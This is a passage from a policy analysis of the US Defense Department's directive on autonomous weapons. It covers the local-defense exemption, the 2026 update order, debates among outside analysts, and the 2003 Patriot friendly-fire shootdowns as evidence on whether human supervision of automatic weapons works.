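This is probably a smaller loosening than it looks. A separate paragraph of the 2023 text requires the military services to conduct legal reviews of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they acquire or modify, and the waiver does not apply to that paragraph. A waiver could, however, remove the senior officials' own check that the legal review is complete and that the department's general counsel took part in it.

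An exempt weapon does not need a waiver. The waiver clause matters for weapons just outside the exemption, such as a perimeter gun that selects people as targets. The Deputy Secretary could use it to let a service field such a weapon without the three officials' approval, and the clause sets no time limit on a waiver.

### The update ordered in 2026

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026, so the 90 days it allowed for updating the directive ended on September 3. Section 3(a) of the memorandum also requires an annual review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

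The deadline passed without a public update. The Pentagon was still revising the directive and the government had not published a new version as of late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report for China's Xinhua news agency based on Washington Post coverage. A new version may have appeared since, but the 2023 exemption is the one to go by until the department confirms a replacement.

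The memorandum does not mention the senior review or its exemptions. It requires the update to be consistent with a broader AI policy that has competing aims. One is "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," which an official could cite to justify widening the exemption or abolishing the review. Another is that AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." The memorandum defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed." This is weaker than the directive's definition of supervision, which requires that operators be able to act before unacceptable damage occurs. If the update replaced the directive's definition with the memorandum's, a weapon could count as supervised even if its operators could stop it only after such damage had occurred.

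Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order, worried that a hasty update would weaken testing and review. He asked how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops, and whether the department had briefed allies on such weapons in their territory. Both questions apply to defensive systems, because the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 were friendly fire and many of the bases these systems protect are in allied countries. Gallego also warned that an adversary might trigger an accident to get the host country to restrict American access to its bases.

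The CSIS analysis recommends that the update treat the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This would suit networked defense, where the radar, the software that picks the target and the launcher may be in different places. Reviewers would then have to judge these parts together, and a change to the software could matter as much as a change to the launcher.

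American diplomacy is weak evidence of the administration's thinking. According to Tan, US and Russian diplomats at the September talks in Geneva pushed to delete requirements that autonomous weapons be predictable and reliable, and that humans review AI-chosen targets before a strike. The Post noted that the 2023 directive contains similar provisions. But a government can resist such language in an international text and keep it in its own policy. The United States also has a specific reason to resist the human-review requirement, which, taken literally, would rule out Phalanx in automatic mode.

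Congress may limit what the Pentagon can change. A Senate committee has approved a draft 2027 defense bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" by law, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress enacted it, the Pentagon could not drop that standard in this update or a later one. The exemption could survive the law unchanged, because the directive has used the same phrase while allowing automatic defensive fire since 2012.

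## How outside analysts read the rule, and whether supervision works

Outside analysts have disagreed about the directive since the week it came out. Even its critics mostly accept Phalanx, but analysts dispute what the rule permits beyond such guns and whether the people supervising automatic weapons can stop them in practice.

### A limit on use, or a route around review

In a joint 2013 review, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic read the 2012 rule as limiting supervised weapons to local defense and ruling out people as targets. Weapons used this way resembled the "automatic weapons defense systems" described in *Losing Humanity*, the groups' 2012 report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. These systems sense an incoming munition and automatically respond to neutralize it. The report's examples were Phalanx, its land version C-RAM and Israel's Iron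 Dome, and the groups did not want a ban to cover any of them.

The two groups reasoned that these weapons run through a preprogrammed sequence in a structured environment, which makes them easier to control than a weapon that operates more freely. This describes Phalanx better than it describes the exemption, which could also cover a gun whose neural network picked the targets. The groups also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision was so limited that the person was effectively out of the loop. A sailor with two seconds to veto a shot may well be in that position. By the groups' test, then, Phalanx falls outside the ban mainly because its programming is simple.

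The groups also claimed that the directive prohibited fully autonomous weapons from using lethal force, and so amounted to a moratorium. They based this on paragraph 4.c.(3), which let unsupervised weapons apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. But paragraph 4.d let three senior officials approve weapons outside those limits. The groups quoted 4.d and called it a waiver of the prohibition.

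Under 4.d, officials approved a weapon if it met a list of requirements, and nobody had to show an emergency, so "waiver" is the wrong word. The directive used that word elsewhere, for a real waiver in cases of urgent military need. Mark Gubrud read the policy more accurately in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a post for ICRAC six days after Carter signed the directive. He wrote that the policy "pre-authorized" supervised weapons that use physical force only for local defense, but that officials could still approve lethal ones that target people.

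Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, also rejects the word "moratorium" and argues that the policy only sets out when a weapon needs extra scrutiny. But Kahn overstates the point in writing that the 2012 text placed no restrictions on development or use, since a weapon that needed the review could not enter formal development without three signatures.

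The two readings are nearly equivalent for any one weapon, since a perimeter gun that selects people needs the consent of the same three officials whether they are lifting a ban or granting approval. The difference matters more for how people in the department behave. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said in April 2021 that he thought current policy required a person in the decision whenever a weapon would kill someone. Gregory Allen of CSIS replied that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. But an officer who believes in a ban is unlikely to ask for approval, so the directive may have had much the same effect as a moratorium.

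By 2023 Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic had changed their complaint to say that the directive does not absolutely prohibit any autonomous weapon. Horowitz cites the same fact in the directive's defense. The two groups conceded that the exception for local defense "may be legitimate," although they misdescribed the exempt weapons as semi-autonomous. They were troubled that officials can still approve weapons that target people and can waive the review when the need is urgent. They want the United States to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with any that operate without "meaningful human control."

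Horowitz answers that a weapon that could not comply with the law of war would fail the legal review anyway. He rejects "meaningful human control" because it implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons receive. He agrees that software that identifies ships or planes is much easier to justify than software that judges whether a person is a combatant. But he would let officials decide whether such software is justified, while Human Rights Watch wants a rule that officials cannot set aside.

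Two of the groups' objections to the 2023 wording apply to defensive guns in particular. The old definition of an unintended engagement covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that nobody meant to target, and the new one covers force "against" them. If a Phalanx destroyed an incoming missile but stray rounds hit a fishing boat, the new wording might not count that as an unintended engagement. The gap is probably small, because the definition still includes excessive collateral damage and a Pentagon official told the groups that the change was meant to broaden it. The revision also dropped a phrase about losing control of a weapon to unauthorized parties. That risk grows when a data link runs to a distant gun, but the glossary still lists enemy hacking among the causes of failure.

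### Whether the categories hold

Gubrud (2015) considers the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons more important than the one for local defense. A semi-autonomous weapon may target people, and it may do much of the searching itself as long as an operator has "selected" the targets. His example is the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which the Pentagon classes as semi-autonomous even though it can look for an enemy fleet and pick out one ship while out of contact with any person. The anti-ship missile avoids the review because someone chose the target beforehand, while a Phalanx that fires at incoming missiles as a sailor watches must meet every condition of the local-defense exemption to avoid it.

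Scharre and Horowitz told Gubrud that the test for autonomy should be what a human has decided to attack. They pointed out that German torpedoes in the Second World War already homed in on propeller noise, and that if such weapons count as autonomous, the debate is about nothing. Gubrud replied that the debate is about future weapons. The torpedo example is a good argument against treating all homing weapons as new, but it doesn't establish how much searching a weapon can do before the operator's choice of target becomes a formality.

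Gubrud would allow automated defenses against incoming munitions, subject to human supervision, limits on range and a ban on automatic return fire. The 2012 rule came close to this, but the looser 2023 exemption for uncrewed vessels is further from it.

In an interview for *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016), Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University, asked whether "select" really means "detect." The directive's glossary partly settles the question. It defines target selection as determining that a target is to be engaged, and a weapon can detect a target without determining that.

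For a weapon to be semi-autonomous under the directive, an operator must select individual targets or a specific group. A sailor who switches a Phalanx to automatic mode selects neither, since the weapon will engage anything fast and inbound. The directive therefore rules out the argument that the sailor made the decision to engage and the computer merely detects what fits. If that argument held, Phalanx would be semi-autonomous and nobody would have to supervise it.

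Just Security wants the Pentagon's update to the directive, which the White House ordered in June 2026, to define how specific a target group must be. Its example is a tank formation that scatters in the 20 minutes before a drone swarm arrives, leaving it unclear whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one. The same question arises in missile defense if an operator approves fire at a salvo of eight missiles and three more then appear on the same course. If the three belong to the group, the weapon can shoot at them as a semi-autonomous system. Otherwise, it is selecting its own targets and needs the exemption. A loose definition of a group would therefore let defensive weapons avoid the exemption's conditions, including the requirement that operators be able to stop them.

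A CSIS proposal by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande would treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system. This would change little for Aegis, whose computers and launchers already form one system. It would matter more for a program that assigns both interceptors and attack drones. The exemption depends on use, so the program would be exempt when assigning interceptors but need senior review to assign attack drones.

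Bondar and Mande want the military to adopt such software faster. They report that in October 2025 Russia attacked Ukrainian cities with roughly 5,300 Shahed-type drones, or about 170 a day, and 222 missiles. Defenders facing that many drones have good reason to want software that assigns the shots.

### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

The best public evidence on supervision comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, describes Patriot's two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

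On March 22 a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The aircraft appeared to be heading straight for the battery, and its identification transponder did not reply when the battery queried it. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They launched, killing both airmen instantly.

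The British board of inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, but it also found many problems on the ground. The computer's criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The battery lacked the codes for a second type of identification signal. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay to headquarters and a poor picture of the airspace. The Army had trained them to engage early and to trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

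US Central Command found that the crew had not been negligent and had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The Ministry's summary does not specify which mode the battery was in, but it states that the crew launched the missile. Requiring a person to approve each shot would therefore not have saved the Tornado.

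The second case is harder to classify. On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's summary, which describes a human decision. Operators at two batteries and a command center all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and each report made the others more confident. The command center then ordered the launch of two missiles.

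Hawley describes the F/A-18 shootdown as closer to an accident. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby so they could check a target before the system fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor hit the F/A-18.

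Hawley's account of the cause is more convincing. He had led the Army's study of how its crews could avoid such mistakes, and he explains how a jet came to look like a ballistic missile, which the official summary does not. The two accounts may also conflict less than they appear to, because readying a launcher in automatic mode amounted to an order to fire, and investigators could have recorded it as one. But Hawley was writing almost 14 years later, and the official finding contradicts him on what the director intended, so the F/A-18 incident is only a probable case of automatic fire.

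An Army board recommended reprimanding the director because he had not aborted the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, and Central Command disciplined nobody.

The local-defense exemption requires that a weapon select only equipment as targets. That condition would not have helped the three airmen, because the system had classified both aircraft as missiles.

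The Defense Science Board (2005) nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defense in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it defended, succeeding against eight and probably the ninth. The board found that the "largely automatic" operating method suited heavy missile attacks. It was a poor match for Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties and Patriot faced only those nine missiles, and the board recommended more operator control.

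Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. But it engaged so few missiles that two of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, about 0.2 percent of its engagements would have been against friendly aircraft. The same automatic mode can therefore be a reasonable risk in a saturation attack but a bad one when most of the traffic is friendly. The exemption covers both situations, because a single ballistic missile in a crowded sky is still a time-critical attack.

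### Supervision under time pressure

Hawley concluded that people are very poor at supervising automatic weapons. He quotes an Army general's description of the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." An operator who has watched the system work for months tends to stop checking it, so when something goes wrong, they need time to understand what is happening. In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The Pentagon had long required "positive human control" of air defenses, but he found that this often meant little more than having someone at the console.

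Giving operators more time helps less than one might expect. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, six times as long as the ten-second decisions in the earlier calculation, and still fired. They needed better information and a reason to doubt what their screen showed.

After 2003 the Army added oversight of engagement decisions and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. It did not lengthen training much, and Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not go as planned. Crews need good training whether a person or the machine selects the target, and training remains a problem in the Navy too. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. Navy investigators found that rushed training and failed equipment had contributed, according to Marine Corps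 Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

*Machine Failing* (2024) examines an earlier stage, how the military buys and develops software, and uses the Patriot shootdowns as a case. Hawley makes the related criticism that the Pentagon usually sets detailed requirements at the start and then moves in one direction through development, testing and fielding, which makes it hard to act on what crews learn later. This complicates Horowitz's argument that ordinary reviews are enough to keep defensive weapons safe, since Patriot went through the ordinary process. However, the Army fielded Patriot long before the directive added its own testing and training rules.

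The defenders' best argument is still that some attacks leave no alternative to automation. Hawley accepts this for large salvos of ballistic missiles, and warns that operators who distrust the automation can also do harm by restricting it. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley thinks this effectively took them out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. After the order, Iraq happened not to fire any more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

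Defenders also point to narrow target sets. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that autonomous weapons are easier to trust in a "cleaner" environment, which favors a gun that engages only what comes within a few kilometers of a ship over Patriot. But Patriot's criteria for an "anti-radiation missile," which also sounds like a narrow class, were broad enough to include a Tornado jet coming in to land.

Horowitz writes that the Navy has used the Phalanx gun safely for decades, most recently against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. He adds that a person normally controls the gun directly, and that operators switch to automatic mode when there are too many threats to handle. Much of the safety record therefore comes from manual operation and shows little about how well a sailor can veto an automatic shot.

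Horowitz puts less weight on the veto than the exemption does. He thinks the important human judgment comes earlier, when a commander authorizes the weapon's use and an operator switches it to automatic. His view is realistic when only seconds remain, but it requires the people in charge to know what they have switched on. If Hawley is right about the F/A-18, the tactical director either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode.

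### What outsiders can check

In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had needed a senior review, but it has since become less forthcoming about these reviews. At a briefing in January 2023, an official told civil society groups that staff were constantly discussing which weapons fell under the directive, but would not comment on individual systems. That August, a senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the department had started using the revised process and that the details were classified. The department did not explicitly say why it would not discuss particular weapons.

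The International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard wrote in 2023 that the review had apparently never been used. That may have been true of the old process, but it doesn't show what has happened under the new one. Kahn credits the revision with "transparent governance," which fairly describes the published rules but not how the Pentagon applies them. The Pentagon can easily defend keeping a weapon's targeting criteria secret, since an enemy could use them to evade or deceive the weapon. It is harder to see how an enemy would benefit from learning only that a gun had qualified for the exemption.

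Evidence about accidents is limited too. The Defense Science Board's full Patriot report is classified, and Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18. Gubrud has proposed that weapons that need only a person's "go" keep an encrypted record of each decision and the data behind it. The record could show whether an operator approved a shot or merely failed to stop it, but only if someone outside the program was allowed to read it.
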